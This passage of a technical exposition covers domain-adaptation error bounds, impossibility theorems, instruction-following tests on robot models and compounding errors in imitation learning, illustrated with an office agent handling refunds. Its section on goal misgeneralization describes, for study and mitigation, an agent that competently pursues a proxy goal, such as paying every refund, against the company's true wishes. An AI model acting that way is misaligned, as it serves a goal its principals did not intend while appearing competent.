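where v is the VC dimension of H, the largest number of examples that the class can label in every possible combination. Ben-David and colleagues experimented with reviews of five kinds of product on Amazon, using linear classifiers with 1,600 word features, for which v is 1,601. They had between 5,000 and 6,000 unlabelled reviews of each kind. For 5,000 reviews the correction comes to about 9.7, although an error rate cannot exceed 1. Bringing it down to 0.05 would take about 420 million reviews of each kind. The researchers left the correction out of their calculations and did not present the results as a numerical guarantee.

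Finding the best linear separator is also computationally intractable, so in practice one has to use a good but suboptimal one. A weaker separator makes more mistakes, which lowers the estimate of the divergence. The estimate is therefore a lower limit on the divergence, whereas the bound requires an upper limit. A low estimate may mean that the old and new requests are alike, or only that the separator was poor.

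### Errors of different sizes

The bound above counts answers as right or wrong, which is too crude for some decisions. A refund that is one euro short is a smaller error than one that is a thousand euros short. Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2009), in *Domain Adaptation*, extend the theory to other measures of loss by replacing the divergence with the discrepancy distance:

disc(S, T) = max over h, h′ in H of |average loss between h and h′ in S − average loss between h and h′ in T|

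For refunds, the loss between two policies could be the difference between the amounts they would pay. If the loss is 1 when the policies give different answers and 0 when they give the same answer, the discrepancy distance is half the HΔH-divergence.

Mansour and colleagues also prove a bound that avoids some double counting. Let h_S be the best policy in the class for the demonstrations and h_T the best for deployment. For any loss that is symmetric and obeys the triangle inequality, the deployment loss of h is at most the sum of

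- the deployment loss of h_T,
- the average loss between h and h_S in the demonstrations,
- the discrepancy distance,
- the average loss between h_S and h_T in the demonstrations.

The difference between the bounds is clearest when the class contains a single policy and nothing shifts. If that policy fails on 3.2% of requests, the new bound is exactly 3.2%. The bound of Ben-David and colleagues is 9.6%, because λ adds the 3.2% two more times. Neither bound is lower in every case, and both include a deployment loss that nobody knows in advance.

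### From classifiers to agents

The theory extends to goal-conditioned agents if we treat each pair of situation and goal as an input. A new goal in a familiar situation is then a new input, as is a familiar goal in a new situation. Policies may choose actions at random, so two of them can partly disagree on the same input. *Learning Domain Invariant Representations in Goal-conditioned Block MDPs* (Han, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) measures this disagreement by the total variation distance between the two policies' probability distributions over actions.

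Averaging this over all pairs gives e_S(π, π′) in the demonstrations and e_T(π, π′) in deployment. If π_G is an optimal policy, every policy π in a class Π satisfies

e_T(π, π_G) ≤ e_S(π, π_G) + d_ΠΔΠ(S, T) + λ

The left side measures how far the agent's behaviour departs from optimal behaviour in deployment, and e_S(π, π_G) measures the same thing in the demonstrations. The ΠΔΠ-divergence is the largest difference between S and T in how much any two policies in Π disagree. Han and colleagues define it without the factor of 2, so the bound has no ½. The joint error λ is the lowest sum of departures from optimal behaviour in S and T that a single policy in Π can reach. The proof is the same as for classifiers, with π_G in place of the right answers.

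Agents add a difficulty that classifiers don't have, because an agent's actions determine which situations it meets next, whereas a spam filter has no influence on which emails arrive. In the full theorem, T therefore describes the situations that an optimal agent would meet in deployment. A company can record the first message of every new request, but it can't record the later situations an optimal agent would meet unless it already has such an agent. Training a separator on incoming requests therefore compares only the starting situations.

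Han and colleagues say the terms involving the new environment are hard to quantify in general. They used the theory to design a method that gives a simulated robot arm the same internal representation of a scene regardless of background. On four tasks with unseen backgrounds, the method closed roughly 40% to 65% of the gap between an ordinary agent and one that had trained directly in a single environment. These experiments changed what the agent saw but not its goals, so they are only indirect evidence about goal shift.

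Yang, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *What is Essential for Unseen Goal Generalization of Offline Goal-conditioned RL?*, deal with new goals directly. They study agents that learn only from recorded runs and never practise. Their theorem limits the agent's shortfall, which is the difference between the expected return of an expert and that of the agent. The return is the sum of all rewards, where a reward that arrives t steps later counts γᵗ times as much, for a discount factor γ below 1. With confidence 1 − δ,

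shortfall ≤ 2R / (1 − γ)² × [imitation loss + expert gap + d₁(T, S) + sampling term]

where R is the largest reward for a single step.

| Term in the brackets | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Imitation loss | How far the agent departs, in the training sample, from a stand-in for the expert, such as the better actions in the recordings |
| Expert gap | How far the stand-in departs from the real expert |
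| d₁(T, S) | Twice the total variation distance between the pairs of starting situation and goal in training and in use |
| Sampling term | √((ln 2N + ln(1/δ)) / 2m), for m samples and a class of N policies |

The theorem has no λ term because Yang and colleagues assume that the expert's policy is right under both distributions. They consider this reasonable, since an agent cannot learn to handle new goals by copying an expert who fails on them. But the assumption excludes some ordinary changes. If the company tightens its refund rules, the clerks who made the demonstrations are no longer experts for the new requests, and the theorem does not apply.

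### Why the agent bound gives no usable number

Yang and colleagues use a discount factor of 0.98 in their experiments, which makes the multiplier 2R / 0.02² = 5,000R. An agent that earned the largest reward at every step forever would have a return of R / 0.02 = 50R, so no shortfall can be larger than that. The theorem gives a tighter limit only if the terms in the brackets add up to less than 0.01.

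The change in the office agent's mix of requests has a total variation distance of 0.35, so d₁ is 0.70. Even if all the other terms were zero, the theorem would limit the shortfall only to 3,500R, which is 70 times the largest shortfall possible. With perfect imitation and unlimited data, contract amendments could rise from 5% of requests to just under 5.5% before the bound stopped ruling anything out.

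The sampling term is also too large. For a single fixed policy and 95% confidence, bringing this term below 0.01 requires more than 18,000 samples. A network with 100,000 32-bit weights can represent 2 to the power of 3.2 million policies, and by the same calculation, reaching 0.01 then requires about 11 billion samples.

Part of the looseness is avoidable. The argument behind the total-variation bound on failure rates also works here and would replace d₁ with d₁ / 2. The shift would still contribute 0.35, which is 35 times too much. Most of the looseness comes from the multiplier. One factor of 1 / (1 − γ), or 50, reflects the number of steps over which rewards count, and the other allows for errors that accumulate over those steps. Han and colleagues have nearly the same multiplier. They score an agent by the discounted share of time it spends at its goal, and a disagreement between two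 policies can change that score by up to 2γ / (1 − γ) times its size, or 98 times for the same discount factor.

The much simpler bound of 38.2% is more informative because it is calculated from the failure rate on whole tasks. That rate already includes the effect of errors that accumulate within a task, so no multiplier is necessary. A developer who can test the agent on whole tasks should use those results. Yang and colleagues' theorem covers the harder case of predicting how well an agent will do from only how closely it imitates the recordings.

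### Using the bounds as advice

Many researchers use these bounds to decide how to train a model, since each term suggests something to reduce. The product reviews offer some support for this. Ben-David and colleagues trained classifiers to tell positive from negative clothing reviews, using a few labelled clothing reviews and many reviews of other products. For books and DVDs, the estimated distance to clothing alone was above ½, so the bound could not usefully predict the error. It was still a good guide to choosing and weighting the training data. Error was higher when the other products were more distant by this measure, and the weighting of the two kinds of reviews that minimized an approximate version of the bound gave low error in every comparison.

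The bound can also show when old data have stopped being useful. For a complexity of 1,601 and a total distance of 0.715, values chosen to resemble the study's real data, the threshold is about 3,130 labelled examples from the new distribution. Beyond that number, the best choice under the bound is to ignore the old examples, however many there are. For the office agent, this would mean collecting checked contract amendments from the sales team and eventually no longer adding old refunds to the training data. The separator helps to decide what to collect, because the requests it most easily identifies as new are those missing from the demonstrations.

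Another use of the discrepancy distance is to reweight existing data. Mansour and colleagues choose weights for the training examples that minimize this distance. Cortes, Mohri and Muñoz Medina (2014) report in *Adaptation Algorithm and Theory Based on Generalized Discrepancy* that this method had outperformed a number of others, and that their own successor to it, which does not rely on one fixed set of weights, did better still.

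When the new distribution is unknown, Yang and colleagues recommend weighting all pairs of situation and goal equally. They prove that this minimizes the largest possible shift if all one knows about the new distribution is a limit on how common any pair can become. For example, suppose no kind of request will ever exceed 60% of the total. The worst new mix is then at a total variation distance of 0.70 from the 70/25/5 mix of the demonstrations, but only 0.33 from an equal mix of the three kinds.

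As with importance weighting, however, no choice of weights makes up for missing examples. Mansour and colleagues show that if a region contains new requests but no old ones, the discrepancy distance is at least the fraction of new requests that fall in that region. For the deletion requests, this lower bound is 0.10, provided that two policies in the class can disagree on exactly those requests.

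A more serious objection is that reducing one term can increase another. A developer could lower the divergence for the legal-review decision from 0.35 to 0.05 by hiding from the agent whether a request is a refund or an amendment. The old and new requests would then look almost the same, but the agent could no longer tell which ones need a lawyer. λ would rise from 0 to 0.45, and since nobody observes λ, the developer would see only the lower divergence. Redko and colleagues warn that a smaller divergence may not help if no classifier does well on both distributions. Methods that make old and new data look alike therefore need to be checked against outcomes from the new distribution.

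### Tests on unfamiliar goals

Yang and colleagues turned their theorem into a training method called GOAT, with at least one technique for each term in the brackets. Their first experiment tested whether an agent can reach places it has never seen reached. The agent moves a point around a plane. Most of the recorded runs end on the upper half of a circle of radius 10, and the test goals lie all around that circle and another of radius 20. The best policy is to move straight towards the goal, so an agent that learns this policy can reach any goal.

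The table gives average success rates over five training runs, for agents that learned from 10 expert recordings or from 50 noisy ones.

| Method | How it learns | 10 expert runs, radius 10 | 10 expert runs, radius 20 | 50 noisy runs, radius 10 | 50 noisy runs, radius 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GOAT | Imitates better actions more strongly, and gives more weight to rare cases | 86% | 48% | 100% | 92% |
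| WGCSL | Imitates better actions more strongly | 82% | 40% | 96% | 81% |
| GCSL | Imitates all actions, treating places that a run reached as its goals | 72% | 3% | 98% | 33% |
| Behaviour cloning | Imitates all actions, with the original goals | 67% | 45% | 57% | 10% |
| CQL+HER | Estimates the value of actions, and distrusts those outside the data | 39% | 1% | 84% | 75% |
| DDPG+HER | Estimates the value of actions without this distrust | 0% | 0% | 60% | 16% |

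With expert recordings, behaviour cloning did almost as well as GOAT on the outer circle. When the recordings were noisy, it copied their errors, and its success rate on the outer circle fell to 10% even though it had five times as many runs to learn from. CQL+HER, by contrast, did much better with more varied data. When it had only a few clean recordings, its penalty on unfamiliar actions kept it in the upper half of the plane.

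In the second experiment, a simulated robot arm or hand had to reach for, push, slide or lift things. In nine tasks, the goals came from the same region as the recordings the agent learned from, and in 17 the starting position, the goal or both lay elsewhere. For example, an agent might learn from recordings of pushing a box around the right side of a table and then have to push it to the left. Yang and colleagues tested each agent on 200 random goals per task.

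| Method | Success on 9 tasks with familiar goals | Success on 17 tasks with unfamiliar goals |
|---|---|---|
| GOAT, with an improved value estimate | 91.2% | 70.9% |
| GOAT | 90.3% | 67.9% |
| WGCSL | 88.1% | 62.1% |
| GoFAR, another form of weighted imitation | 83.3% | 40.5% |
| CQL+HER | 68.7% | 46.5% |
| MSG+HER, which combines several cautious value estimates | 68.5% | 43.1% |
| GCSL | 62.3% | 28.8% |
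| Behaviour cloning | 59.5% | 21.7% |
| DDPG+HER | 44.6% | 23.7% |

These 2023 results come from small networks that learned one skill at a time from at most 20,000 recorded runs. Current agents build on large models with far broader training, so the percentages do not indicate how often they would fail on a new goal. The comparison between methods is more informative. WGCSL and GoFAR differ by less than 5 points on familiar goals but by more than 21 on unfamiliar ones. In one task, GoFAR lifted objects to low positions 95.2% of the time but to high positions only 7.6% of the time.

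The experiments also show that the shift term reveals little about how difficult a new goal is. In both reaching to the left and sliding an object far away, the training and test goals do not overlap, so d₁ has its maximum value of 2. The best version of GOAT succeeded 99.9% of the time at the reaching task and 25.1% at the sliding task.

The size of a term in the bound also doesn't indicate how much a remedy for it will help. Yang and colleagues started with behaviour cloning, added one technique at a time, and measured success on the unfamiliar goals after each step. Treating the places a run reached as its goals, which creates more training examples, added 7.1 points. Imitating better actions more strongly, which narrows the expert gap, added 24.3 points. Giving more weight to rare cases, the only technique aimed at the shift itself, added 4.5 points. The order of the steps may have affected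 these figures, but most of the improvement on unfamiliar goals came from learning more from the recordings of familiar ones.

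## When new goals call for behaviour the demonstrations never showed

An agent that has learned to move straight towards its goal can reach places that no demonstration reached, because the same behaviour is right everywhere. For other new goals, the demonstrations fit several policies that prescribe different actions. The joint error λ in the domain-adaptation bound depends on which policy is right, so nobody can calculate it from the demonstrations.

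### Two policies that agree on every demonstration

Suppose the office agent learned to handle refunds from cases in which every customer asked within the 30-day return period and the clerks paid them all. Paying everyone who asks and paying only those who ask within 30 days are both policies that fit these cases. If 10% of refund requests then start to arrive late, the agent would pay them under the first policy but not the second.

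The right policy depends on what the company wants. A strict company wants the agent to refuse late requests, and a generous one wants it to pay them. The two companies could have the same demonstrations, because their clerks never saw a late request, and could now be receiving the same messages. Even a million more examples wouldn't show the agent which policy is right. Further demonstrations would only contain refunds within the 30 days, and unlabelled requests (those without the right decision attached) would only confirm that 10% are late. An agent that tosses a coin for each late request is wrong on half of them at either company, and any policy that does better at one company does worse at the other.

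Under the bound, deployment error is at most the sum of demonstration error, half the divergence, and λ. The class of policies determines where the late requests appear in this sum.

| Policies in the class | Half the divergence | λ at the strict company | λ at the generous company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay everyone; pay within 30 days | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| Pay everyone; pay nobody | 0 | 0.10 | 0 |

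If the class includes the 30-day policy, its two members disagree only on late requests, so the developer can detect the divergence in the unlabelled data and knows that the error could be as high as 10%. If every policy in the class ignores the date, the divergence is 0, because paying everyone and paying nobody differ on all requests, old and new. λ is then 0.10 at the strict company, where even the best policy in the class gets the late requests wrong, and 0 at the generous one. The developer has the same data in both cases, so they can't tell which value applies. If they assumed that λ was 0, they would certify a 0% error rate for an agent that pays everyone, but its true error rate at the strict company would be 10%.

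### The impossibility theorems

*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) proves that, in general, no learning method can avoid this problem by studying the new requests before it chooses a policy. The learner in the paper receives any number of labelled examples from the demonstration distribution and any number of unlabelled ones from the deployment distribution. It succeeds if, with high probability, its deployment error is close to that of the best classifier in the class.

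They consider the assumptions of covariate shift, a small divergence and a small λ. Covariate shift means that the same request calls for the same decision before and after the change.

| Assumptions | Enough to guarantee success? |
|---|---|
| Small divergence and small λ | Yes |
| Covariate shift and small λ | No |
| Covariate shift and small divergence | No |

The two negative results have the same form. However small λ or the divergence is required to be, there are two distributions of requests on which every learner can fail. For any learner and any sample sizes, some assignment of right decisions satisfies both assumptions but, with probability at least 50%, gives the learner a deployment error of at least 50%, which is no better than random guessing. The theorem about small λ applies to classes that contain a few nested rules, such as a series of spending limits. The theorem about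 small divergence applies when the VC dimension of the class is much smaller than the number of possible inputs.

The proof uses two tasks that resemble the strict and the generous company. The correct decisions for the two tasks are the same on every request that can occur in the demonstrations and opposite on every request that can occur in deployment. Since the learner gets the same data from both tasks, it chooses the same policy for both, and that policy's error rates on the two tasks in deployment add up to 100%. So for any sample, the error rate is at least 50% on one of the tasks, and there is one task for which this happens at least half the time.

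Such a conflict can exist even when the divergence is small. In a version of the paper's example, the old refund claims, which the clerks refused, are all for odd amounts from €1 to €99. The new claims, which the company wants to pay, are all for even amounts from €2 to €100. Each policy in the class pays claims below some limit. Any range of amounts contains almost equal numbers of odd and even ones, so half the divergence is 0.02. But a policy that pays the new claims also pays the old ones, so λ is 1.

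Covariate shift holds in this example only because no amount occurs both before and after the change, so no two decisions can contradict each other. The same is true of free-text requests, since customers rarely write exactly the same message twice. As the paper points out, when the possible inputs far outnumber the examples, almost any pattern of right decisions is consistent with covariate shift.

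No real company would decide refunds by whether the amount is odd. The theorems describe the worst case, so they rule out a guarantee but don't predict how often agents will fail.

Reweighting the old examples to match the new requests doesn't always help either. Suppose refund claims are spread evenly up to €1,000, and the clerks paid all of them except those between €700 and €900. The agent must learn a single limit below which it pays. The best limit for the demonstrations is €700, which is wrong only for the 10% of claims above €900. Now suppose all new claims are above €900. If the company still wants to pay them, the €700 limit is wrong every time, and an agent that gives weight only to old claims above €900 is right every time. If the company has decided to refuse them, the €700 limit is always right and the reweighted agent is always wrong. The developer sees the same old decisions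 and new claims in both cases, so they can't tell from this data whether reweighting will help.

Stronger assumptions make learning possible, but the learner may still need a great deal of data. Ben-David and Urner show in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation and the Utility of Unlabeled Target Samples* that even under very strong assumptions, the total number of examples a learner needs can grow without limit as the set of possible inputs grows. But in some settings most of these examples can be unlabelled, which makes them much easier to collect.

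### When making old and new requests look alike raises the error

Many adaptation methods train a network to represent old and new data in similar ways. As in the earlier example of the legal decision, this can lower the divergence but raise λ. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which λ rises from 0 to 1.

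The old inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 0, and the right answer is "yes" above −0.5. The new inputs are spread evenly between 1 and 2, and the right answer is "yes" below 1.5. A rule that answers "yes" between −0.5 and 1.5 makes no mistakes on either set. Now suppose the network adds 1 to every old input and subtracts 1 from every new one. Both sets are then spread evenly between 0 and 1, but their right answers are opposite at every point. At 0.7, for example, the right answer is "yes" for an old input and "no" for a new one. A rule that is perfect on the old inputs is therefore wrong on all the new ones.

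Zhao and colleagues also prove a general lower bound. Let d_Y be the Jensen–Shannon distance between the right answers in S and T, and let d_Z be the same distance between the representations. This distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no outcome in common. If d_Y is at least as large as d_Z, then

ε_S + ε_T ≥ ½ (d_Y − d_Z)²

The office agent should send 5% of requests to the legal department in the demonstrations and 40% in deployment, so d_Y is about 0.37. If the representations are identical, the two error rates add up to at least 7%.

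This bound is often far too low. As Zhao and colleagues acknowledge, it gives 0 in the example with the shifted inputs, although the true sum is 100%. *Domain Adaptation with Asymmetrically-Relaxed Distribution Alignment* (Wu, Winston and colleagues, 2019) proves a sharper limit for a classifier that makes no mistakes on the old data. Its deployment error is at least the difference between the two shares of "yes" answers, which is 35% for the legal decision. This is because an agent that cannot distinguish old requests from new ones sends the same share of both to the legal department. If it correctly sent 5% before, it still sends 5% when it should send 40%.

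Zhao and colleagues observed a similar effect in experiments with three collections of digit images. They trained a network on labelled images from one collection while making its representations of that collection and a second one look alike. Accuracy on the second collection rose quickly, peaked within 10 iterations, and then gradually fell. Accuracy on the first continued to rise, so a developer who monitored only that collection would have missed the decline.

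Wu and colleagues propose a weaker requirement. New requests must still resemble old ones, but their proportions can differ, and the method limits only the density ratio between the two representations. The legal decision's share rises eightfold, from 5% to 40%, so a limit of 8 still allows a perfect agent. As with the density-ratio bound, an agent that errs on 1% of old requests could err on 8% of new ones. The method can also match new requests with old ones that called for a different decision, and measuring that error requires checking some new decisions.

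### Assumptions that restore a guarantee

Developers can still obtain guarantees if they are willing to assume more about the goals.

| Assumption | What it requires of the goals | A change that would break it |
|---|---|---|
| Stable expert, with overlap | The clerks' way of deciding is right for the new requests, and each of these could have occurred in the demonstrations | The company tightens its refund rules, or customers ask for something new |
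| Stable causes | Customers' needs become more or less common, but customers with the same need still write the same kinds of messages | A new web form changes how customers ask for amendments |
| Checked decisions from deployment | Somebody can judge the new requests correctly, and later requests resemble the checked ones | The mix of requests changes again after the check |

A stable expert is not enough if the demonstrations don't overlap with the cases the agent faces under its new goals. The clerks may know what to do with a late refund, but if none arrived during the demonstrations, the agent has nothing to copy. When there is overlap, the developer can use importance weighting.

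Under the assumption of stable causes, the customer's need causes the message. Statisticians call the simplest version label shift. A developer can then estimate from unlabelled messages how common each need has become, and correct for the change. According to Zhao and colleagues, earlier work also corrected for some changes in how needs produce messages, provided the changes followed a known mathematical form. These methods assume the needs themselves are familiar, so the office agent could not use them to decide what to do with its first request to delete personal data.

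Checking decisions requires the fewest assumptions about how the old goals relate to the new ones. In the refund example, checking one late request is enough to distinguish between the two policies. If the developer checks refund requests at random and 10% are late, 29 checks have a 95% chance of including at least one late request. A real agent could have learned many more than two policies, so the developer would need more checks. In *A theory of learning from different domains*, Ben-David and colleagues show that with the best weighting of old and new examples, their error bound is never looser than the bound for new examples alone.

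### Capable agents that pursue the wrong goal

Suppose the company is strict and the agent has learned to pay everyone. When a late request arrives, the agent finds the order, calculates the amount and makes the payment without a mistake. This is a case of goal misgeneralization.

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) describe when this can happen. They distinguish the true goal from a proxy goal, such as paying everyone, that usually calls for the same behaviour. A level is a situation in which the agent can train.

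- A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is best for the proxy goal is also best for the true goal.
- A level is C-distinguishing if some policy that is best for the proxy goal falls short of the best achievable return on the true goal by more than C.

A proxy-distinguishing shift is an increase in the share of C-distinguishing levels, from α in training to β in deployment. All other levels are non-distinguishing. In the refund example, late requests are the distinguishing levels, and they make up none of training (α = 0) and 10% of deployment (β = 0.10).

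Ordinary training maximizes the average return, but in practice only to within some ε of the maximum. If returns lie between 0 and 1 and α is at most ε, Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that some policy meets this standard in training but pursues the proxy goal in deployment, where its return is more than β × C below the best possible. For example, if ε and α are both 1%, β is 90% and C is 0.8, the shortfall exceeds 0.72. A policy that ignores the true goal loses return only on distinguishing levels, which are too rare in training to lower its average by more than 1%. The theorem establishes only that such a policy exists, so training may or may not find it.

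Their alternative is to minimize the largest expected regret. An adversary picks the levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best achievable return, and the agent trains on them. If the agent ignores the true goal, its regret is high on distinguishing levels, so the adversary picks more of them. Any policy within ε of the optimum for this objective is also within ε of the best true return under every mix of the available levels. This is the strictest form of competence guarantee, one that holds for every goal in a set.

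The result does not contradict the impossibility theorems, because it assumes the developer can train on distinguishing levels and reward the right behaviour there. For the office agent, somebody would have to create late refund requests and specify that the agent should refuse them. An adversary can find the cases in which the two goals differ, but the company still has to specify which goal it wants.

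Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the idea in three simulated mazes, with a mouse as the agent. They trained some agents on no distinguishing levels, some on only distinguishing levels, and the rest on mixes in which between one in 100,000 and one in 10 levels were distinguishing. They then tested each agent on distinguishing levels.

| Maze | True goal | Proxy goal | Share of distinguishing levels that ordinary training needed |
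|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top left corner | About 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | About 1% |
| Keys and Chests | Open chests | Collect keys | About 10% |

In Cheese in the Corner, all the regret-based methods worked with 1% of distinguishing levels, and some worked with fewer. The best method, ACCEL, keeps a stock of levels with high regret and makes random edits to them. When it could calculate regret exactly, it worked in all three mazes at every share of distinguishing levels above zero.

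Calculating exact regret requires knowing the best achievable return on every level, which the researchers found with an algorithm that solves the mazes. In most real tasks, a developer would have to estimate regret instead, by comparing the agent's current return with the highest it has achieved on that level. This estimate failed in Keys and Chests, where ACCEL did worse than ordinary training. The distinguishing levels there have 10 keys but only 3 chests, so the agent rarely earns a high return by chance. If it has never done well on a level, the estimated regret is too low, and the adversary neglects the level.

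The methods also work poorly when distinguishing levels are extremely rare. If there are none, an adversary that only replays existing levels cannot find any. ACCEL prevented misgeneralization even with none to start from, but only when its edits could turn ordinary levels into distinguishing ones.

### Robots that receive new instructions in familiar scenes

Robot models provide a direct test of whether an agent has learned to follow instructions or only to repeat what it usually did in each scene. A vision-language-action model produces a robot's movements from camera images and a written instruction. Researchers often evaluate these models on LIBERO, a benchmark of simulated tasks such as putting a bowl on a plate. Most LIBERO scenes have only one task, so a model makes the same movements whether it follows the instruction or repeats what it usually did in that scene.

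*Stable Language Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a test in which the researchers replaced every instruction with a generic command such as "do something". The table shows how often a variant of the robot model π0 still completed the original task. *When Does Language Matter?* (2026) describes what differs between the tasks in each of LIBERO's four suites.

| Suite | What differs between tasks | Success without a real instruction |
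|---|---|---|
| Spatial | Layout | 79.0% |
| Object | Objects | 96.2% |
| Goal | Only the goal | 5.4% |
| Long | Objects, layout and goal | 69.4% |

The model needed the instruction mainly in the Goal suite, where several tasks share the same scene. In the other suites, a high success rate is poor evidence that a model follows instructions.

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-PRO*, changed the tasks themselves. The models OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5 averaged between 82% and 99% success on the original suites and did about as well when the researchers reworded the instructions. When the instruction called for a different object or action, no model succeeded more than 4% of the time on any of the 40 tasks, although all the objects and actions had appeared in training. In one example, a model that received "xxx" as its instruction still put the salad dressing in the basket.

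Zhou and colleagues also changed some objects in the scene along with the task, which may explain part of the failure. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) asked for a different object that was already in the scene, such as the tomato sauce instead of the alphabet soup. Success fell almost to zero, and the robots, though still able to handle objects, tended to carry out the original task.

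In *LangGap*, Hou and Zhao (2026) wrote 59 new tasks for existing LIBERO scenes, changing only the instruction. They first checked that each task was physically possible, then gave π0.5 twenty attempts at each.

| Change to the instruction | Tasks | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 93.8% |
| Different object | 38 | 29.3% |
| Different destination | 13 | 0% |
| Different description of where the object is | 5 | 11.0% |
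| Different action with a drawer | 3 | 31.7% |

π0.5 succeeded in 750 of 800 attempts at the original tasks, so by Hoeffding's inequality its failure rate on those tasks is at most 10.6%, with 95% confidence. On the new tasks, it failed 78.6% of the time. A separator that compared only the initial camera images would have found no difference between the two sets of tasks.

More demonstrations helped, but mostly when there were few new tasks. After training on 56 demonstrations of one new task, success on it rose from 3.75% to 90%, which Hou and Zhao attribute to memorization. Training on five new tasks and one original task raised success on the new ones from 0% to 28%, but only to 4% when the training data included all 40 original tasks. These were small training runs on a single graphics card, so they don't show what larger and more varied data could achieve. Hou and Zhao also cite an audit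 that found fewer than 2% of the instructions in robot training data were linguistically unique.

The models may encode the instructions correctly and still not act on them. *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) covers simulated and real robots. When the instruction named a different visible object, all the models mostly picked up the one they usually handled in that scene. Yet simple classifiers could accurately identify the requested object from the models' internal activity. *When Vision Overrides Language* (2026) proposes to remedy this kind of failure by comparing the model's actions with those of a version that receives no instruction, then amplifying the difference. The paper reports gains of up to 15.5%.

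In *InstructMove* (2026), however, a benchmark where the robot needs the text to identify its target, π0.5 could use a valid description to find a new target in an unchanged scene. Its failures on LIBERO may therefore be due to how it was trained and which scenes it saw, rather than a fixed inability to follow instructions.

Scores on reworded instructions do not show whether newer models follow their instructions. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports that ABot-M0, a robot model built on the language model Qwen3.5-4B, succeeded on 83.9% of LIBERO-Plus tasks with reworded instructions, without additional training. But the reworded instructions describe the same tasks as before, so a model that ignored the instructions could also do well.

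## Longer goals and accumulating errors

The robots in these tests received new instructions but started from familiar scenes. An agent pursuing a new goal soon leaves familiar situations, because each action changes what it meets next. Suppose the clerks who demonstrated contract amendments always worked on the current version. If the office agent opens an outdated version by mistake, it has to choose its next action without an example. A goal with more steps gives it more chances to reach a situation that the clerks never demonstrated.

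### Errors that stay small and errors that spread

Suppose an agent has a 99% chance of taking the right action at each step, regardless of what happened before, and a single mistake makes it fail the task. It would complete 90% of 10-step tasks (0.99¹⁰), but only 37% of 100-step tasks. To complete 95% of 100-step tasks, it would have to get 99.95% of its steps right.

This calculation assumes that the agent is as reliable after a mistake as before it. An agent that learned by imitation may be less reliable afterwards, because competent demonstrators rarely made the mistake and so rarely showed how to recover from it. The table compares an agent that returns to the demonstrated path immediately after each mistake with one that never returns. Both have a 1% chance of a mistake at each step on the path.

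| Steps in the task | Chance of no mistake | Expected wrong steps if the agent recovers at once | Expected wrong steps if it never recovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 20 | 82% | 0.2 | 2.0 |
| 100 | 37% | 1 | 37 |

Going from 10 steps to 20 doubles the number of wrong steps for the first agent and nearly quadruples it for the second.

### Where the square comes from

Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell proved a general limit in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (2010). It applies to behaviour cloning, which simply copies the expert's recorded actions. Let L be the number of steps, let each step cost between 0 and 1, and let ε be the agent's average error rate per step in the situations that the expert reaches. Then

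expected cost of the agent ≤ expected cost of the expert + L²ε

Until its first mistake, the agent has done exactly what the expert would have done, so it is still in a situation of the kind the demonstrations contain. If its error rate there is ε_t at step t, the chance that its first mistake comes at step t is at most ε_t. In the worst case, every step from then on costs 1, and there are L − t + 1 of them. The extra cost is therefore at most

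Σ ε_t × (L − t + 1) ≤ L × Σ ε_t = L × Lε

The L² arises because the first mistake can happen at any of L steps and can then spoil up to L steps. The multiplier in Yang and colleagues' bound arises the same way, but with a discount factor in place of a fixed number of steps.

An agent's expected loss can be as large as its average error rate times the square of the task's length. If all its mistakes come at the first step of a 100-step task, where it errs half the time, its average error rate is only 0.5%. But each of those mistakes spoils all 100 steps, so the expected loss is 50 steps, or 100² × 0.005.

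### Learning from corrections

More demonstrations of the same kind lower ε, but they still cover only the situations the expert gets into. In a 2011 paper, Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Bagnell proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. The developer trains the agent on ordinary demonstrations and then lets it run. An expert looks at the situations the agent got into and records the right action for each. The developer adds these corrections to the training data, retrains the agent, and repeats the process. For the office agent, a clerk would look at the outdated contract on the screen and record that the next step is to close it and open the current version.

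The extra cost is then at most about u × L × ε, plus a remainder that stays bounded if the number of rounds is large enough. ε is the lowest error rate that any policy in the class achieves on all the situations collected, including those that followed the agent's own mistakes. u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If a clerk can always repair a mistake in two steps, u is about 2, and with an error rate of 1% over 100 steps the limit is about 2 extra steps, compared with 100 for behaviour cloning.

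DAgger helps less when mistakes are hard to undo. If the agent sends a signed contract to the wrong customer, even the best clerk may be unable to save the task. In that case u can be as large as L, and the bound again grows with the square of L. The method also takes a lot of expert time and requires letting a half-trained agent act, at least in a simulation.

### When plain imitation does not get worse with length

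Dylan Foster, Adam Block and Dipendra Misra showed in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) that behaviour cloning can keep error from growing with the length of the task, without any corrections. They compare whole runs instead of single steps. The main argument is short if the expert always makes the same decision in the same situation.

Suppose the agent picks any policy, out of a class of N, that matches the expert in all n demonstrations. A policy that would depart from the expert somewhere in more than a share p of runs has a chance of at most (1 − p)ⁿ, which is less than e^(−pn), of matching all n of them. Adding this up over N policies shows that, with confidence 1 − δ, the agent departs from the expert in at most this share of new runs:

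p = ln(N/δ) / n

The share does not depend on the number of steps. With a million policies, 1,000 demonstrations and 95% confidence, it is 1.7% whether the tasks have 10 steps or 100. An agent that never departs from the expert during a run never reaches a situation that the expert would not have reached.

This is compatible with the limit of L²ε because ε can shrink as the tasks get longer. For the same number of demonstrations, longer ones contain more decisions to learn from.

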